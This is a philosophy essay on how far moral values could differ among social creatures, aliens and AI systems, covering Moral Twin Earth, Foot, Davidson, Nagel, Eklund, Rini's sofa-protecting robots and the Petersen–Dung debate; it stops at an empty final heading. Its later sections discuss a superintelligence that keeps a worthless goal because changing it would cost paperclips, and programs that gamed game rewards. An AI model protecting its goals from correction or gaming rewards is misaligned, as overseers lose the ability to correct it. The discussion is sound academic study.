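Social creatures may be limited in how much their values can differ, because they face similar problems. One is how to cooperate when each can gain by cheating. Suppose two foragers meet, and each can either share food or cheat. If both share, each gets 3 points. If one cheats and the other shares, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both cheat, each gets 1. In this prisoner's dilemma, a forager gets more by cheating whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so two foragers who care only about their own points will both cheat and get 1 each.

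The result can change if they may meet again. Let *p* be the chance, after each meeting, that there will be another. Suppose each forager shares until the other cheats, and then cheats forever. One who always shares can expect 3 + 3*p* + 3*p*² and so on, which adds up to 3 / (1 − *p*). One who cheats now gets 5 at once and 1 at every later meeting, which adds up to 5 + *p* / (1 − *p*). Sharing is at least as good if

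3 / (1 − *p*) ≥ 5 + *p* / (1 − *p*).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − *p*) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*p*, so *p* must be at least (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

| Chance of meeting again | Expected points from sharing | Expected points from cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 5.25 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 9 |

Any creatures with these payoffs, human or not, could do well by returning help and punishing cheats, so we might expect intelligent aliens who live in groups to have something like fairness and trust. Under permanent retaliation, a single misunderstanding ends cooperation for good. A milder policy, tit for tat, is to copy whatever the other forager did last time. With these payoffs it is stable only if the chance of meeting again is at least two thirds, because otherwise a forager does better by alternating between cheating and sharing.

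The argument shows that cooperation can last once it exists, but not that it will begin. If everyone else always cheats, a forager does best by cheating too, so mutual cheating is also stable. A creature might also share only because it feared retaliation, and so behave like a trustworthy creature without seeing anything wrong with betrayal. Even if all social creatures do come to value fairness, realists gain little, since Street could explain the agreement by the usefulness of valuing fairness.

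Creatures that never meet the same partner twice have nothing to lose by cheating, and neither do those that can't recognise a cheat when they meet one again. A creature too strong for others to harm has little to fear from retaliation. If it still got 3 points when everyone turned against it, the required chance of meeting again would be (5 − 3) / (5 − 3) = 1, or certainty. In a later book, Hume imagined the reverse case, a species of rational creatures too weak to make humans feel their resentment. He thought people would be bound by humanity to treat these creatures gently, but that justice would not apply.

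*The Politics of the Self* (2008) imagines stranger creatures, called Super-Anchorites, who each care only about what happens to themselves at the present moment. Even if they met a thousand times, the threat of retaliation wouldn't affect them, because they don't care about the next meeting.

Darwin's bees are also an exception to the argument from repeated meetings, at least in how they treat their brothers. The argument might give intelligent bees a reason to keep their promises to other hives, but it gives them no reason to spare a drone, who has no sting and can't retaliate once he is dead. The workers need one another's cooperation, but natural selection can produce that through kinship, without bargaining.

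### The Babyeaters

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, published the story "Three Worlds Collide" in 2009. In it, a human starship meets aliens called Babyeaters, who have far more children than their society can feed and eat most of them. The children are conscious and die in pain. In the species' past, a parent who spared its own children would have used up food that belonged to everyone, like the cheat among the foragers, so the Babyeaters came to regard eating their children as the model of good conduct. They have something like fairness, as the argument from cooperation would lead us to expect, but it requires them to kill their children in a way humans find unbearable.

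The ship then meets a third species, the Super Happy People, who have abolished their own pain and can't tolerate anyone else's. They propose to change the Babyeaters so that they eat their children before the children become conscious, and to change humans so that they no longer suffer. In return, they would adopt some human and Babyeater values. Yudkowsky wrote one ending in which the humans accept the change and another in which they destroy a star to cut the Super Happy People off from the rest of humanity.

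Human beings can understand these values as an anthropologist understands a foreign custom, whether or not the values count as morality. We can say what the bees value, how they came to value it, and what an intelligent bee might see in it, since people also make sacrifices for a community and feel ashamed when they fail it. Street mentions a creature that would be harder to understand, one that takes the fact that something is purple as a reason to scream at it. We could predict when it would scream, but we couldn't say what it saw in screaming. A human reader can much more easily understand why the Babyeaters are appalled that humans let all their children live.

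## Moral Twin Earth: how different a morality can be and still be one

Darwin's bees think it a duty to kill their brothers, and it seems natural to call this part of their morality. It would be odd to call a creature's screaming at purple things part of its morality. Philosophers disagree about what makes the difference. Some think it depends on how creatures use their judgments, such as to praise, blame and decide how to act, while others think it depends on what the judgments are about.

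### The missionary and the cannibals

R. M. Hare, who thought a hard-bitten person could predict what others would call kind, took the first view. In *The Language of Morals* (1952) he imagined a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals with a grammar book that gives him their word for "good". He and the islanders can discuss morals quite easily, but the islanders are surprised that he calls people good if they are meek and gentle and don't collect scalps. They use the word for people who are bold and burly and collect more scalps than average.

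Hare thought the translation was correct because the islanders use their word to commend people, as English speakers use "good". If each word only described the people it applied to, so that the missionary's meant "meek" and the islanders' meant "bold", both sides would be right and would have nothing to argue about. Merli (2020), in *Return to Moral Twin Earth*, states the underlying principle that people who mean different things by their words are talking past each other. Hare therefore separated the meaning of "good", which the islanders and the missionary share, from their differing criteria for applying it. According to Moral Apologetics' *John Hare’s God’s Command, 4.3, Prescriptivism*, he cared about this distinction because he wanted people of different cultures and generations to be able to discuss morals with one another.

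Commending is not quite enough to show that the islanders' word means "good", though. People can commend a burglar's nerve without thinking him a good man, so the word might mean "brave". To rule this out, the missionary would have to learn whether the islanders feel ashamed of collecting too few scalps, and whether they think a bold man who betrays his friends is still good. Hare later gave a fuller account, which *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts* (Eklund 2026) summarises as the view that moral judgments prescribe actions, apply to everyone in the same situation, and override other considerations.

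### From water to right and wrong

In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam described a planet called Twin Earth, which is just like Earth except that its lakes and rivers contain a liquid with a different chemical formula, XYZ. It looks and tastes like water, and the inhabitants call it "water". In 1750 nobody on either planet knew what these liquids were made of, so a farmer on Earth and his counterpart on Twin Earth might have had exactly the same ideas about what they drank. Putnam argued that their words still referred to different liquids, because each farmer used "water" for the liquid around him. If a visitor from Earth says that a lake on Twin Earth doesn't contain water and a local says it does, both are right. Once they learn the chemistry, they can agree to use two words.

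Richard Boyd, a moral realist, proposed that moral words get their reference in a similar way. Roughly, "right" refers to whatever natural property causally regulates how people use the word. *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) gives the example of a society whose praise and blame depend on whether an act maximises happiness. In that society "right" would refer to the property of maximising happiness, even if nobody had realised it. This appeals to realists because people could then make discoveries about rightness, as chemists did about water.

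Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons attacked this theory in the early 1990s with a moral version of Putnam's story. The people of Moral Twin Earth use "right" and "wrong" much as we do. They usually try to do what they call right, and they give such judgments special weight when they decide how to act. Horgan and Timmons assume for the sake of argument that the promotion of good consequences regulates moral talk on Earth. On Moral Twin Earth, a set of duties regulates it instead. This comes from a slight difference in temperament, since the twins feel guilt more readily than we do and sympathy less readily.

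Suppose a man from Earth and a woman from Moral Twin Earth have promised a dying friend to spend his savings on a marble tomb. After the funeral, the man says it would be right to give the money to a hospital, and the woman says it would be wrong. On Boyd's theory their words refer to different properties, so both may be right. If they were arguing about water, learning that their words referred to different things would end the argument. But they still have to decide what to do with the money, and each still thinks the other is about to make a moral mistake. Horgan and Timmons concluded that they really disagree, and that moral words do not get their reference as "water" does. *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* similarly states the objection as being that causal theories are plausible for proper names and for natural kinds such as water, but not for moral words. According to Freiman's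 *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* (2014), the problem also affects several other theories on which natural facts settle the moral facts.

Boyd's defenders can reply that people sometimes disagree without contradicting each other. A couple who want to see different films on the same evening disagree about what to do, although neither has said anything false. If the executors' quarrel is like this, they would still disagree after learning what their words refer to, even if Boyd were right. This reply explains why the executors keep arguing, but not why each thinks the other is mistaken, since the couple need not think that about each other. Elliott and Isserow, in *Moral Kombat*, defend a different kind of naturalism and argue that disagreement between communities creates no special difficulty for it.

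Others distrust the intuition itself. Jorn Sonderholm tried to debunk it in 2013, and Horgan and Timmons replied to him in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. Some caution is reasonable, since the story gives the twins our own word, "right", which encourages us to assume that they mean what we mean. Tersman (2009), in *Attributing Moral Judgments*, avoids this by asking when it is appropriate to translate strangers' words with our moral terms, the same question the missionary faced.

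Both sides can agree that the twins have a morality, but it isn't a very strange one. Plenty of people on Earth would build the tomb, for reasons Kant would have recognized. The example suggests that two moralities can rest on different principles, but it doesn't show that having the right role in people's lives is enough to make something a morality. To show that, we need a rule that has this role but much stranger content.

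### A duty to clasp one's hands

The British philosopher Philippa Foot supplied such a rule. In "Moral Arguments" (1958) she accused Hare and others of a "private enterprise theory of moral criteria", because they let each person decide what counts as a reason for a moral verdict. In "Moral Beliefs", published soon after, she imagined a man who thinks he has a duty to clasp his hands three times in an hour and praises others for doing it. He seems to meet Hare's conditions. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018), Foot denied that this could be a moral belief without some special background connecting the clasping with human good or harm.

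Foot compared moral judgment with pride. A gardener who thinks her pumpkin has won a prize can be proud of it, but she can't intelligibly stay proud once she learns that someone else's won. Nor can anyone be proud of laying one hand on the other three times in an hour, unless it was difficult, perhaps because of a recent stroke. Satisfaction is not pride if it has the wrong sort of object, and Foot thought that a "pro" attitude is likewise not a judgment that something is morally good.

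According to *Is Moral a Dirty Word*, Hare originally held that a man's moral principles are simply the universal principles he acts on. Foot replied that a rule against stepping on the lines between paving stones would not be a moral principle, even for someone who always obeyed it and expected others to do the same. She proposed seriousness and a concern with human good and harm as two marks of the moral.

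Hare could answer that the hand-clasper does hold a moral belief, and a silly one. If the man would give up his job for it, lie awake after forgetting, and bring up his children to clasp, it seems stubborn to deny that he regards clasping as a duty. But anyone who met him would ask why he thought it was so important. We would understand him at once if he said that a god would otherwise send a plague, but if he said that clasping had no effect on anyone and mattered for no further reason, we would probably think of a compulsion before a morality. This favours Foot's view, at least as an account of what people look for when they decide whether a belief is moral.

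Foot's condition has to change slightly for non-human creatures, because a bee's duties concern the good of bees. Her account of injury can be extended to them. An injury is bad for a person because it stops part of the body from doing its work, and other creatures also have parts with work to do. On this reading, the bees have a morality, since their terrible duty is good for the hive, and so do the Babyeaters, but the creature that screams at purple does not.

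Foot later gave up a different part of her early view, the claim in "Moral Beliefs" that everyone has reason to be just, because people depend so much on one another's help. In 1972 she argued that morality, like etiquette, gives reasons only to people with suitable desires, and that a man who rejects it may be a villain without being inconsistent. She still thought that facts about human life determine what morality is about. An alien could therefore recognise our morality, describe it correctly and have no reason to follow it.

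### Davidson on strangers who can't be translated

Foot's question about the hand-clasper is really a question about interpretation: on what grounds could anyone say that this is what he believes? Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, asked it about beliefs of every kind. His target was the idea that some people might have a system of concepts so unlike ours that nothing they said could be put into our language. Davidson argued that we can't make sense of this idea. His reasoning went roughly as follows:

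1. We can't tell what strangers mean by a sentence without knowing a good deal about what they believe, and we can't tell what they believe in any detail without knowing what their sentences mean.
2. We can get started only by assuming that they are right about most things, and matching the sentences they accept with circumstances in which we think those sentences would be true.
3. So if we succeed in interpreting people, we will find that they agree with us about most things.
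4. If we can't interpret any of the sounds that some creatures make, we have no good reason to think that the sounds express beliefs.
5. So we could never be in a position to judge that others had radically different beliefs or concepts.

The second step is usually called the principle of charity, though Davidson stressed that it isn't a kindness. In his example, a type of two-masted boat called a ketch sails past, and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." If his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, you will probably conclude that he uses "yawl" for what you call a ketch, not that he has misjudged where the mast is. You change your interpretation of his word to avoid attributing a strange belief to him.

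Davidson also considered a way around the argument. If we could translate Saturnian, and the Saturnians could translate Plutonian, they could assure us that the Plutonians had a language even though we could not understand it ourselves. Davidson answered that we would first have to know that the Saturnians were translating. If they seemed to tell us that they had translated something that made no sense to us, we would start to doubt our understanding of Saturnian.

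Suppose visitors use the word "vorn" for acts such as whistling near a well, giving a child a left shoe before a right one, and telling the truth on a hill. If we translate "vorn" as "morally wrong", we credit them with many moral beliefs that baffle us. By Davidson's method, we should look for a better translation, such as "unlucky". We would go back to "morally wrong" only if we learned something that made the beliefs less baffling, for example that the visitors think whistling poisons water. We could therefore never identify a wholly alien morality as a morality, because anything that led us to call it one would also make it less alien.

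This gives Foot's condition a deeper basis. A connection with good or harm is part of what lets us count the hand-clasper as thinking that clasping is a *duty*, rather than thinking something else or nothing in particular.

But the argument is weaker for morality than for belief in general. Charity requires agreement about most things, and moral beliefs are only a small part of what anyone believes. The visitors might agree with us about wells, shoes, hills, hunger and pain. We might then notice that someone who does a vorn thing hides it, that the others shun him when they find out, and that he tries to make amends. This would give us good reason to think that "vorn" played the same role as "wrong", even if we had no idea what vorn acts had in common. Davidson accepted that translation can fail locally if most of it succeeds. So his argument rules out recognising creatures that are alien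 in every respect, but not creatures that are alien only in what they condemn. We would still share something with these creatures, because we could recognise the shunning as a punishment only if we could see that it hurt.

Davidson also wrote that when other people think differently from us, no general principle or evidence can force us to decide whether the difference lies in their beliefs or in their concepts. If he is right, there may be no answer to whether the woman from Moral Twin Earth has a different opinion about rightness or a different idea of it. He denied that his argument proved that all speakers share one scheme of concepts, because if we can't make sense of saying that schemes differ, we can't make sense of saying that they are the same either. So his argument doesn't support the claim that all rational creatures share a morality.

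### Nagel and the people who stay nine years old

Davidson's conclusion was about what we could ever be in a position to judge. Thomas Nagel objected, in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), that reality may contain things we could never conceive. His main example, discussed in detail in *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward 2009), is of people with a permanent mental age of nine. Many things exist that they could never learn to understand. Nagel then imagined beings whose minds are as far above ours as ours are above theirs, and who could say that certain things are real but that we can't conceive of them. He added that these things would still be real and beyond our conception if the higher beings did not exist, since taking them away would not change the rest of the world.

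In a later book, which The Marginalian (2012) quotes, Nagel again wrote that the truth may be beyond our reach because of our "intrinsic cognitive limitations". A reader of AskPhilosophers doubted his earlier comparison with nine-year-olds, who Nagel had said can't understand Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism. The reader suggested that nine-year-olds are very clever and merely lack the time and information, and asked whether someone who kept a nine-year-old's brain for ever might eventually learn the equations. If so, the example fails. But Nagel needs only one truth that such people could never grasp, and it would be surprising if there were none.

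Edward's more serious complaint is that Nagel makes it seem natural to believe in truths beyond us but never answers Davidson's reasons for denying that a truth could be expressible only in some other language. Davidson's main reason was that we have no grasp of truth apart from translation. On the best account of truth we have, he thought, "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. To give such a condition for a foreign sentence, we have to translate it.

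Edward also thinks Nagel and Davidson may not disagree as much as Nagel supposed. A child who knows the rules of chess watches a game in which one player resigns. Others explain that the winner could have forced checkmate in four moves. The child knows what every word means but can't follow the explanation, and tests suggest she never will. So there can be truths we can state in our own language but not understand. Davidson could accept that superior beings know many such truths, and deny only that they have truths we couldn't translate. A superior morality of this kind would use ideas we already have, such as trust and harm, in reasoning too complicated for us to follow, as the reasoning of an advanced machine might be.

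In one way, Nagel's reply works for values as well as for facts. People with a permanent mental age of nine would probably miss some wrongs that adults recognise. They might see nothing wrong with a lawyer who advised both sides in a lawsuit without telling either, or with a man who obtained a woman's consent by making her feel guilty. It would be rash to assume that ordinary adults recognise every wrong. Nagel thought that general ideas such as "exists" and "true" can apply to things of which we have no more specific idea. "Harm" and "wrong" may be similar, so there could be wrongs that involve kinds of harm we can't conceive. This would satisfy Foot, because those wrongs would still be connected with harm.

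The comparison with electricity doesn't hold in every respect. Electricity behaves as it does whether or not anyone understands it, but it is less clear that people could have a *duty* that none of them could ever understand, since nobody could fairly blame them for neglecting it. We don't blame a nine-year-old for failing to notice a conflict of interest, though we may still think the failure did some harm. So Nagel's reply makes it plausible that our acts matter in ways we can't conceive, but it doesn't follow that we have duties we can't conceive.

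Even the point about harm depends on realism. If moral truths follow from what an agent values, as Street thinks, then what matters to a higher being gives that being reasons, but it gives us reasons only if it connects with something we already value.

Nagel's higher beings also differ from us only in being more advanced, as adults differ from nine-year-olds. Adults still have the feelings they had at nine and can remember how lying looked to them then. A creature whose approval rested on a passion with no human parallel would differ from us without being more advanced, so the comparison with nine-year-olds doesn't help us imagine it. People who have never seen colour are a closer comparison, because they lack an experience rather than intelligence.

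It would also be hard to tell the two cases apart. The nine-year-olds have evidence that adults know more about electricity, since the adults' radios work. If higher beings told us that some ordinary practice was wrong for reasons we couldn't follow, we would have no comparable evidence to show whether they understood morality better than we do or merely had different values.

### Rival versions of "ought"

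Nagel's example involves people who fail to understand something, but the philosopher Matti Eklund's *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017) raises a problem that would remain even if everybody understood everything. McPherson's review of the book, also titled *Choosing Normative Concepts*, introduces the problem with a character called Bad Guy, who has bad motives and does bad things. Bad Guy's community has a concept that Eklund writes as "ought*". They use it as we use "ought", to settle what to do and to criticise people who go against it, but it applies to different acts. If you tell Bad Guy that he ought not to have done what he did, he can reply that he ought* to have done it, and you will both be correct. He can match every criticism you make in your terms with one in his, which McPherson calls an "alarming symmetry".

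Asking which of the two concepts people should use doesn't settle the matter, because "should" is one of our words. If we say that people ought to be guided by "ought", Bad Guy's community can say just as truly that people ought* to be guided by "ought*". Eklund argues that asking which concept is privileged doesn't help either. If "privileged" means "the one we ought to use", the other community will have a matching word, and the same problem returns. If it means something descriptive, such as being simpler or more fundamental in nature, we can still wonder why a concept with that feature should guide us. Neither reading captures what we wanted to ask. Eklund calls it rather desperate to insist that there is a real question here that nobody can put into words, because a question that nobody can state is presumably one that nobody can think.

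A comparison with mathematics shows why the problem is hard to dismiss. *The Normative Pluriverse* (Eklund 2020) discusses Justin Clarke-Doane's suggestion that ethics might be like geometry. Euclid's geometry and its rivals are all consistent, and each may be true of its own kind of space, so pure mathematicians needn't ask which is correct. But even if every consistent ethical theory were likewise true of its own kind of "ought", a person considering a lie would still have to decide whether to tell it.

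Some variations on "ought" cause no trouble. Eklund defines "ought+" so that it applies to everything we ought to do except helping someone across the street on a Thursday. There are facts about what we ought+ to do, but they wouldn't make anyone hesitate to help on a Thursday. A rival to "ought" is worrying only if it plays the same part in life, which Eklund calls having the same normative role. McPherson complains that Eklund's book never describes this role in much detail, although most of the argument depends on it.

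The problem is most serious for what Eklund calls ardent realists, who think that reality itself favours some acts over others. A less ambitious realist can say that there are objective facts about what we ought to do and equally objective facts about what we ought* to do, and that no further question remains. Eklund says this may be his own view.

An ardent realist can instead deny that "ought*" is possible. If the twins on Moral Twin Earth must be talking about rightness because they use their word as we use ours, then perhaps any word with the role of "ought" must refer to what we ought to do. Bad Guy would then simply be wrong about what that is. Eklund replies that it is mysterious how a word's role in guiding action could settle which acts it applies to. Late in his career, Hare tried to show how, arguing that judgments which guide action, apply to everyone and override other considerations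 must lead to a form of consequentialism. If so, the scalp-collectors misapply their own word. But even if Hare's argument works, another community might make judgments with a slightly different set of features, and we could ask why anyone should prefer ours.

Camil Golub suggests that we should argue with the other community. If their concept really competes with ours, we can use ordinary moral reasoning to try to show that our claims are true and theirs are false. But Golub relies on the idea of an acceptable standard of reasoning, and Eklund sees no reason why the other community shouldn't have its own version of "acceptable" too.

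The last possibility is that the further question is not about any fact. Clarke-Doane and Olle Risberg think that someone who knows both what she ought to do and what she ought* to do has only a decision left to make. The two executors would be in this position if Boyd were right about their words. They could agree about every fact, including what is right in his sense and in hers, and still have to choose between the hospital and the tomb. Eklund thinks this may be correct, but points out that a doubter could start again by asking whether to be guided by what to do or by what to do*.

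## Rini's robots: moral conclusions that humans cannot follow

In *Raising good robots* (2017), an essay on whether machines should share human morality, the philosopher Regina Rini describes imaginary robots that show moral concern for people, other robots, most animals and sofas. They take as much care not to damage a sofa as people take not to hurt a baby. When asked why, they give an explanation that nobody can make sense of. We could recognise their morality more easily than that of the visitors who condemned "vorn" acts, because we would agree with the robots about almost everything except the sofas.

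Rini compares their explanation with a move in the board game Go. In 2016 a Google program called AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, the leading human player. In the second game AlphaGo made a move, now known as Move 37, that expert players did not make. Some commentators thought it was a mistake, and Lee left the room. AlphaGo won that game and three of the others. Even if the program had been able to talk, the experts might not have understood its reasons for Move 37.

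### Celestial and Organic morality

Whether the robots could be right about sofas depends on what morality is, and Rini distinguishes two traditional views. On the "Celestial" view, morality is objective and applies to anyone who can make choices. Rini places Plato, Kant and the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick in this tradition. On the "Organic" view, which Rini associates with Aristotle, Hume, Darwin and Bernard Williams, morality comes from a particular kind of creature's nature, so creatures with a different nature may have a different morality.

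If the Celestial view is correct, there is a truth about whether sofas matter, and humans may have missed it. Evolution made people partial to their own children, for example, and machines need not inherit this bias. Rini imagines a driverless car taking your two children to school on a slippery road when three other children step out in front of it. The car can avoid them only by swerving into a flooded ditch, where your children will almost certainly drown. A car that reasoned "from the point of view of the universe", in Sidgwick's phrase, would swerve. Most parents would be horrified, but they could follow the reasoning that three deaths are worse than two. The sofas are a harder case because nobody can see any argument for protecting them, good or bad.

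If the Organic view is correct, sofas may matter in the robots' morality but not in ours. Robots are not born and do not age, so a morality that suits them would probably differ from one that suits us. But the robots could still be mistaken by their own standards, because Organic philosophers expect creatures to reflect on the values they start with and remove inconsistencies.

Rini's central point is that we could not tell whether a machine had discovered a better morality than ours. Its conclusions would eventually have to differ from human opinion, or we would gain nothing from it. AlphaGo's victories showed that it played well because the rules of Go define winning. But we have no agreed list of moral truths to check a machine's conclusions against, and if we had one, we wouldn't need the machine. If robots began to protect sofas, for example, we would not know whether they had made moral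 progress or broken down. Rini expects that people would switch them off in either case.

Go does differ from the case of the sofas, although one victory is weak evidence that a particular move was good, because a player can win despite a blunder. To test Move 37 properly, someone would have to play many games from the same position, with and without the move, and count the wins. Nobody knows what to count in the case of the sofas. Even so, we may sometimes be able to tell progress from breakdown, depending on why the robots' explanation makes no sense to us. There are at least four possible reasons.

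### Why the explanation might fail

The argument may simply be too long. Perhaps the robots start from claims that everyone accepts, such as that suffering is bad and that promises should be kept, and reach their conclusion about the sofas after ten billion steps. Each step would be easy, but no one could read them all in a lifetime.

Or we may lack a fact. Suppose some kinds of upholstery foam can feel pain. Anyone who learned this would immediately see why the robots are careful. The robots might have noticed it through senses that people don't have. Dorobantu (2024), in *A for Artificial, but Also Alien*, mentions technology that can detect a person's breathing and heartbeat from the way the body disturbs Wi-Fi signals. A robot that used it might discover pain in sofas in a similar way.

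A third possibility is that we lack a concept the robots have. They may protect babies and sofas because both have a certain quality, which the robots also find in some bridges but not in any armchairs. We could learn their word for this quality and list the things they apply it to, but we would not see what those things had in common.

Finally, we may lack a concern that the robots have. Suppose they tell us that sofas have an unusual ratio of padding to frame, and that they value this ratio for its own sake. We could measure the ratio and predict exactly what they would protect, but we still wouldn't see why anyone should care about it, just as we can't see why Street's imaginary creature screams at purple things. Dorobantu thinks a conscious AI would probably have concerns unlike ours, because its body, needs and experience of time would be different. Even if its behaviour looked like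 a human virtue, its motives might not be human. This is openly speculative, and a machine trained on human writing might share more of our concerns than Dorobantu expects.

Rini suggests that we should accept strange moral views from machines if they can give "intelligible reasons", which are reasons we can at least see someone might find morally motivating. Pain in the foam would be an intelligible reason, but the padding ratio would not. The long argument is harder to classify because each step is intelligible but the whole is not.

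### What a proof checker can do

Mathematicians can already check proofs that are too hard to read. They can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The person using the checker doesn't have to understand the proof.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal AI system had solved a famous problem about the equations for fluid flow. The system had proved that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time, a question that had been open for about 90 years. OpenAI released a written proof and a version in Lean. According to OpenAI's account, quoted on Simon Willison's blog, the AI agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while solving the problem, and translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

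NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the 166-page proof is correct but have learned little from it. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had a similar experience with an earlier result on a related problem, obtained with the help of language models. Scientific American reports that Lean confirmed that proof while the models' English explanation was still "barely readable", and that the two mathematicians then began to work out what each step meant.

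A checker could do the same for the robots' ten billion steps, and people would have to read only the premises and the conclusion. Ordinary science could often supply a missing fact. If the robots claimed that torn sofas give off a poison, chemists could test the air. If the robots made a long series of such predictions and all came true, we would have good reason to believe the next one. Pain in the foam would be much harder to confirm because a sofa can't report pain, but that would be a problem for the science of consciousness rather than for ethics.

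Even in mathematics, Lean can confirm only that a conclusion follows from what someone has typed. People have to judge whether the formal statement captures the original question. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that anyone can run the Lean proof for the fluid problem, but the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, and other mathematicians must decide whether it meets the prize conditions. The institute requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance by mathematicians, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*.

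The same difficulty would be much worse in ethics, because someone would have to define words such as "harm" for the computer. Rini describes a pianist who will die of gangrene unless a surgeon amputates her hand. The pianist swears that she would rather die than be unable to play, but she has a fever and may not mean it. People who agree on these facts can still disagree about whether amputation would harm her. If the robots' definition of "harm" gave the wrong answer in her case, we might learn nothing about harm from their proof, even if it were flawless.

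The premises are another problem. Mathematicians rely on a few axioms that they rarely have reason to doubt, whereas a moral argument may rely on many separate judgments about right and wrong. Suppose the argument about sofas uses 100 moral premises, each 99 per cent likely to be true independently of the others. The chance that they are all true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If one is false, the conclusion might still be true, but the argument would no longer establish it. Someone who finds the conclusion absurd could also take the proof as evidence that a premise is false. Philosophers regularly reason this way, often sensibly, but a mathematician surprised by a theorem seldom can.

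A checker can therefore make us only as confident in the conclusion as we are in the premises. The premises would need other tests, and the obvious ones are weak. We could wait to see whether people came to agree with the robots after long reflection, but that would help only with conclusions that humans can reach. We could also check whether machines from several manufacturers agreed about sofas, but their agreement would be weak evidence if they had learned from the same human writing or from one another. Even machines that had learned independently might agree because they had the same odd concern, as two hives of intelligent bees would agree about their brothers.

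### Petersen: learning a goal means reasoning about it

Rini assumes that machines which taught themselves ethics would move away from human morality. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, gives a reason to think they might stay closer to it. He was responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human, might pursue a pointless goal, such as making paperclips, and turn everything, including people, into paperclips.

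Petersen points out that even this goal is too vague for anyone to program in full. Do staples count? Does a paperclip count if it is too small to hold paper, or if there is no paper left to hold? The machine would have to work out the answers, and Petersen argues that in doing so it would be led towards ethics:

1. Programmers cannot specify a complex goal completely in advance, so a machine has to learn what its goal is.
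2. It has no deeper goal to measure the answer against, so it must look for the answer that fits best with everything else it believes and wants.
3. An agent whose goals fit together must be able to cooperate with its own future self.
4. For software that can be copied and altered, there is no sharp line between a future self and a separate successor, or between its own goals and those of the people who made it.
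5. There is no sharp line between its makers' goals and other people's either, so it will try to reconcile everyone's.
6. Trying to reconcile everyone's goals is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

To support the third step, Petersen uses Street's example of Hortense, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on the anaesthetic. But she knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Hortense seems less like one person with an odd preference than like two people at war. (Street's other example, Indy, avoids this problem because he really is calm on Tuesdays.)

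The argument is weakest where it moves from a machine's own future to the wishes of its makers. A woman whose parents brought her up to run the family bakery can know exactly what they hoped for and still decide to be a dentist, without her plans being incoherent. A machine might likewise learn what its makers wanted and treat this as information about them, not as part of its own goal. Petersen admits that the argument depends on a series of claims that are each plausible but less plausible together, and he puts the chance that a superintelligence would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. He also makes an exception for a machine with a goal simple enough to specify completely, such as making as many copies as possible of one precisely described piece of metal.

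If Petersen is right, the robots would protect sofas only because doing so helped to reconcile the goals of people and other creatures. We might still be unable to follow their reasoning, because nobody could work through a calculation that included billions of people's goals. But that would be because the argument was too long, which a checker would help with, and not because the robots cared about something alien to us.

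### Dung: knowing what is right and not caring

Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, accepts that a more intelligent machine might be better at ethics, but argues that it might still have bad goals. He defends Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. Intelligence here means skill at achieving goals, whatever they are.

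A machine whose only final goal is making paperclips could write excellent papers on ethics and see that its goal was worthless. It would still have no motive to change the goal, because changing it would probably lead to fewer paperclips. In a summary for general readers, Dung compares the machine to someone who wants their football team to win and so has a reason not to become a person who wants the other team to win.

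The same summary gives some historical evidence for the other side, which Dung takes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Very few great scientists supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg named as a striking exception, and perhaps intelligence helped the rest see what was wrong. This is poor evidence for a general link between intelligence and moral insight, since many of the scientists who left Germany were Jewish and had little choice, and two German Nobel laureates in physics, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, supported Hitler enthusiastically. Even a strong link in humans might not hold for machines, which can have very different goals.

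Dung also considers a metaethical argument that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. It assumes that there are moral truths, that a superintelligence would know them, and that whoever judges an act wrong is motivated to avoid it. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards the first assumption, moral realism, and 41 per cent the third, internalism. Dung replies that internalism is not comforting, because internalists would say of an immoral machine what they say of the amoralist. If it called killing wrong and then killed everyone for raw material, they would conclude that it had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

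This reply is convincing, but it also shows that we could infer little from the robots' behaviour. They might protect sofas because they had concluded that sofas matter morally, or because someone had accidentally trained them to want sofas intact. Such accidents happen easily with current methods. Developers often train AI systems with a numerical reward, and Dung mentions programs that, instead of playing a video game properly, learned to collect points by exploiting a flaw, for example by moving in circles forever. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to do a wide range of difficult real-world tasks no matter which reward it was trained with. If it couldn't, a broadly intelligent machine could have only certain goals.

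Petersen and Dung disagree mainly about whether a machine already has a definite goal when it begins to reason. As Dung says, a machine that wants paperclips, and knows exactly what it means by "paperclip", has a reason to protect that goal from change. But if a machine is still working out what it wants, it has no settled goal to protect, and moral reasoning might influence which goal it adopts. Real systems could be of either kind, or could change from one to the other during training, so neither philosopher has shown what greater intelligence would generally lead to.

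### Correct values that leave us out

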